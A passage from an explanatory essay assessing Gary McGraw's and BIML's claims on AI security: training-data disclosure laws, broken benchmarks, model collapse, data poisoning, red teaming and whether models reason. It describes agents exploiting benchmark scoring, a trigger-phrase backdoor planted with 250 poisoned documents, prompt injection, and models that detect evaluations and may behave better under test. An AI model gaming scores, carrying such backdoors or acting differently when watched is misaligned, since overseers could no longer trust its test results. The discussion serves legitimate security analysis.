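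Farrow raised the most serious objection with McGraw, which is that knowing where the data came from wouldn't explain how the model works. McGraw agreed, but said that it would give "some idea about what the machine became" and that this was better than nothing. The comparison with food is weak because people know roughly what salt does to the body, but nobody can say how a given share of Reddit data affects a model's answers. A label would be more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a model was trained on a source that a hospital refuses to rely on.

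Makers can also object that their choice of data is a trade secret. The Lawfare article unintentionally supports this objection, because if data are a company's main advantage, a full list would show competitors what to collect. Cost is a stronger objection to a duty to inspect trillions of items than to a duty to list sources, since makers should already have that list.

Lawmakers have settled for summaries of training data. The European Union's AI Act has required makers of new general-purpose models to publish one since August 2025, and makers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template requires the names of large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including who owns or supplied the data, whether the datasets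 contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

These rules provide part of McGraw's label, though a list of the largest sources could omit a small one that matters. In the month California's law took effect, *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) still described training data as opaque. Mossel wants the data opened for a scientific reason, which is that outsiders without access to it struggle to tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or repeated someone else's work.

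Neither law would reveal much about recursive pollution. A maker can report the synthetic text it produced on purpose, but not the machine-written pages its scraper collected unnoticed.

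## How McGraw's claims about AI have held up

Even a complete list of a model's training data wouldn't show a customer how secure the model is. On 13 May 2026, McGraw, Figueroa, McMahon and Bonett argued in BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* that no available test would either. They say a company can't simply choose the AI with the best score on a security benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.

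### Why a high score isn't enough

One reason is that benchmarks tend to measure how well an AI system performs security tasks rather than how secure the system itself is, as McGraw told Goldman (2026) a few weeks earlier in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*. A model might be excellent at finding flaws in other people's code and still leak a customer's records because a web page it read contained an instruction to do so.

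The scores are also unreliable. A published benchmark's questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well from memory. Agents, which are models that take actions such as running code or browsing websites, can also exploit weaknesses in the scoring. BIML cites UC Berkeley research on eight of the most prominent agent benchmarks, which found that it was possible to get a near-perfect score on every one without completing a single task. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, describes a separate study that found severe problems in eight out of ten popular benchmarks. In one task on WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the scoring accepted an agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes" for the length of a journey, although the right answer was 63 minutes.

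This is good evidence that many benchmarks are bad, but BIML goes further and calls them "fundamentally broken". Researchers can keep questions secret and repair faulty scoring. Both studies also concern tests of what agents can do, so they don't show that every security test must fail.

BIML's better argument is that security is a property of a whole system, which would apply even to a flawless benchmark. Suppose two companies use the same model, one to answer questions from public leaflets and the other to read incoming email and make payments. A malicious email can do serious damage only at the second company, but the model's benchmark score is the same at both.

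Testing the complete product would help with this. Crash tests measure whole cars, and buyers find the ratings useful. But an attacker, unlike a crash barrier, can study the product and look for a better way to attack it, so a security score can cover only the attacks that the testers thought of.

A week after the paper came out, the security writer Bruce Schneier reposted its summary in *On AI Security* (2026), adding only "Good report". McGraw didn't change the argument over the summer. The abstract for his November talk at Purdue University, also called *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), has the same wording as the paper's summary.

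### Counting what companies do

The paper compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when the software industry was preoccupied with buffer overflows and penetration testing. Most security people now talk about prompt injection (malicious instructions in a model's input) and red teaming in much the same way. Over the next decades, software security moved on to analysing code and designs, and then to studying how companies organise the work. BIML thinks AI security will "probably" develop in the same way.

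The last of those steps produced the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which McGraw, Sammy Migues and Brian Chess first published in 2009. In *BSIMM*, McGraw describes it as a study of existing software-security programmes, not a how-to guide. Assessors record which activities each company carries out, such as hiring outside penetration testers, and a company can then compare itself with the others. Black Duck, which now runs the survey, counts 128 activities. The sixteenth edition covers 111 organisations, according to TechIntelPro's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026).

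BSIMM isn't a security meter either, because it counts what companies do, not how often attackers succeed. A company could carry out most of the 128 activities and still ship a serious flaw. BIML accepts this and warns that "no matter what we do" there will be no meter for AI.

An AI version would also need enough companies that do the work well. McGraw raised this in May 2026 on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, his monthly interview series, with Phil Venables, a former head of security at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud. Venables thought the field was "on the cusp" of being ready. He said banks already have teams that check their models, because they have used algorithms for years, but such teams are rare elsewhere. A survey done now might mostly describe banks. A survey of common practice is also useful only if some of those practices work, and nobody yet knows which ones do in AI security.

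In the meantime, BIML recommends good assurance processes and cleaning up the data that models learn from, which it calls "WHAT piles". Most companies rent their models, so they can follow only the first recommendation.

### Recursive pollution

In March 2024, McGraw told Farrow that recursive pollution, in which faulty model output ends up in later training data, was "the most important one" of BIML's top ten risks. He added, "It's happening fast. The math is bad."

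He was relying on work that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next version on that, and repeated the process. Given the start of a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth version produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the damage was much smaller.

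Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that the web doesn't work like this. People add model output to the human writing that is already there, and the human writing stays. The difference shows up clearly in linear regression, a simple statistical model where they could calculate the result exactly. Let c be the error that comes from training once on noisy data. If each round's output replaces the previous data, the error after n rounds is c × n. If the output joins the earlier data, the error is at most

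c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds about 1.65c. After 100 rounds, then, replacement gives an error of 100c and accumulation one below 1.65c. The reason is that each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with small language models and image generators.

That result removes the worst case, but synthetic data can still do harm. Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a simplified setting in which a fixed share of the training data is synthetic. They found that even when the share is small, adding more data eventually stops improving the model. They call this levelling-off "collapse", but it is much milder than output that drifts from architecture to jackrabbits.

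Language models have improved enormously since McGraw warned about pollution, so it hasn't yet caused a visible general decline. McGraw has since changed his emphasis. In March 2026 he told the security entrepreneur Gadi Evron, on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, that academics study the end state and give too little attention to the damage on the way there. He called that damage "beigeification", the gradual loss of whatever is unusual.

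Evron expected competition to solve the problem, because so much money is at stake that companies that ignore it will fall behind. McGraw replied that "mass appeal is much easier if you're beige", and gave television as an example. His reply is a good one, because competition removes only the faults that customers notice and dislike, and many customers may be content with average answers.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) provides some evidence of beigeness. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. But this doesn't show that recursive pollution is responsible, because the models also learned from much of the same human writing, and their makers fine-tuned them towards similar ideas of a good answer.

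The claim that pollution is the leading *security* risk is less well supported. When McGraw listed well-known hacks of 2025 for Evron, he included attacks that stole data through ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini without the user clicking on anything, but none of his examples involved recursive pollution. A slow loss of variety may do more harm in the end, but BIML hasn't estimated either kind of harm, so ranking pollution first remains a judgement.

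### Poisoned data

In slides from February 2021, McGraw called data the "MOST IMPORTANT aspect" of machine-learning security. BIML disagreed sharply with Raff and colleagues about deliberate poisoning, which makes it a useful test of this claim.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how much poisoned training data an attacker needs. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. They mixed in documents that began normally, then contained a trigger phrase, then continued as gibberish. These documents were meant to create a backdoor, so that a model would behave normally until given the phrase and then produce nonsense.

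The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

Bigger training sets offered no protection in this experiment, although many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. Almost anyone can write 250 web pages, and an engineer checking a random sample of the data would be very unlikely to find one of them. This makes Raff and colleagues' near-zero estimate much harder to defend if it is based on the effort involved.

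However, the study didn't measure how often attackers try this. They would have to get their pages into a company's training data and past its filters, and later training might weaken the backdoor. The backdoor in the study produced gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and the researchers couldn't say whether the same number of pages would be enough to cause more dangerous behaviour or to affect much larger models.

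Poisoning is a more serious threat than the sceptics thought, but that isn't enough to make data the most important thing. McGraw's own account of prompt injection points to a different cause. In June 2026, on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, he described a language model as a parser that "can't distinguish data from control". A clean training set wouldn't fix that, because the fault is in the design. McGraw could answer that a malicious prompt is data too, and BIML does include inputs in its analysis. But if "data" covers everything that enters the system, the claim that data matters most is true almost by definition and does little to help an engineer decide what to protect first.

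### Red teaming

McGraw's position on red teaming updates his attack on penetrate and patch. "You cannot pen test your way to security," he told Farrow in March 2024, and he called red teaming models to see if they are safe "a crock of shit". In March 2026 he put it more precisely, telling Evron that red-team reports and similar evaluations were "fancy badnessometers". McGraw had used the term "badness-o-meter" for software testing tools in the 2000s. Such a meter can show that a system is bad, but a reading of zero means very little.

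Apostol Vassilev, who leads an AI security team at the US standards agency NIST, told Goldman that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, which is a reason to agree with McGraw. If he's right, a clean red-team report shows only that the team didn't find a way through. But McGraw was dismissive of red teaming, while Vassilev advised companies to keep doing it so that they find new attacks before criminals do. The hacker conference DEF CON similarly concluded in a report, summarised in Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, that red teaming alone can't protect against new threats.

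Language models also pose a problem that testers of ordinary software rarely faced. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. If so, even a long run of clean results would be weak evidence of how the model will behave after release.

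McGraw's dismissal of red teaming overlooks its use in comparing systems. For example, a team could try the same 100 attacks on two models and find that 50 succeed against the first but only one against the second.

A customer choosing between the two models learns something important from the first one's high failure rate. McGraw's insult doesn't account for this, but the badness-o-meter does, since it can reliably detect a high failure rate. The second model's result is harder to interpret, because the model might be hard to attack or the team might not have thought of the attack that works. Red teaming is therefore better for ruling models out than for declaring one secure, which is close to what McGraw said about testing tools 20 years ago.

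McGraw would rather look inside the model. His guest in June 2026 was Tim Schulz, head of Starseer, which builds tools for this. Schulz said that linear probes, small detectors trained to recognise one concept in a model's internal activity, catch abuse much better than guardrails outside the model. Both men have a stake in the method. McGraw (2026) lists a seat on Starseer's technical advisory board from 2026, another at the security firm Vaultree from 2024, and an earlier one as chair at Calypso AI.

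### Reasoning and concepts

A probe for a concept can work only if the model's activity carries some information about that concept. This casts some doubt on what McGraw told Farrow in March 2024, that language models "are not things that reason" and that there was "no possibility of thought or concepts or anything", only relationships between words. His statement combines a claim about what the models can do with one about whether they understand anything, and the two claims have held up differently.

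McGraw was wrong about AI's ability. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, enough for a gold-medal score. A model can pass many tests by repeating an answer from its training data, the difficulty Mossel raised, but these problems were new and required written proofs.

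McGraw might object that the models still only predict the next word, but producing text one piece at a time puts no obvious limit on the calculation behind each piece. If working out a valid proof for an unfamiliar problem isn't reasoning, then "reasoning" no longer refers to an ability that anyone can test.

Whether language models understand is harder to settle. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that corresponded to Texas, a word that wasn't in the question. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". So the model had gone through an intermediate step about the state, and that step affected the answer.

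This is evidence of something that serves some of the functions of a concept. That something falls short of a role in Letter Spirit, whose norms a person could read directly. The evidence also can't show whether there is any understanding in a richer sense.

But uncertainty about the mechanism counts against McGraw's confidence too. In the same 2024 interview, he said of neural networks that "we still don't know how they do what they do". In June 2026 he told Schulz that people still don't understand much about representations. It is hard to rule out that a network has concepts without knowing how it represents things. BIML's 2020 report was more careful, and described models that generalise well as having a "somewhat fluid" representation.

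Hofstadter, McGraw's former supervisor, publicly changed his mind about AI. In *The Economist* in June 2022, he called the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 to nonsensical questions "cluelessly clueless". A year later, in an interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared AI would soon leave human beings far behind. He was especially surprised that something like deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. His own group's programs depended on going back and forth, as when the Examiner used a half-recognised role to regroup the segments of a letter. But that July, in an essay in *The Atlantic*, he attacked GPT-4's attempt to write in his voice.

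McGraw has made no such announcement, but his more recent claim is narrower. In May 2026 he told Venables that a model can predict the next token (a word or piece of one) but "doesn't really have a hunch", and that it has no eureka moment connecting two unrelated fields. He suggested that people in security might be paid for intuition, inspiration and insight once AI does the routine work. Venables was less sure. He said a model can generate any number of possible attacks and score them, and he didn't know whether that might amount to better intuition than a person's.
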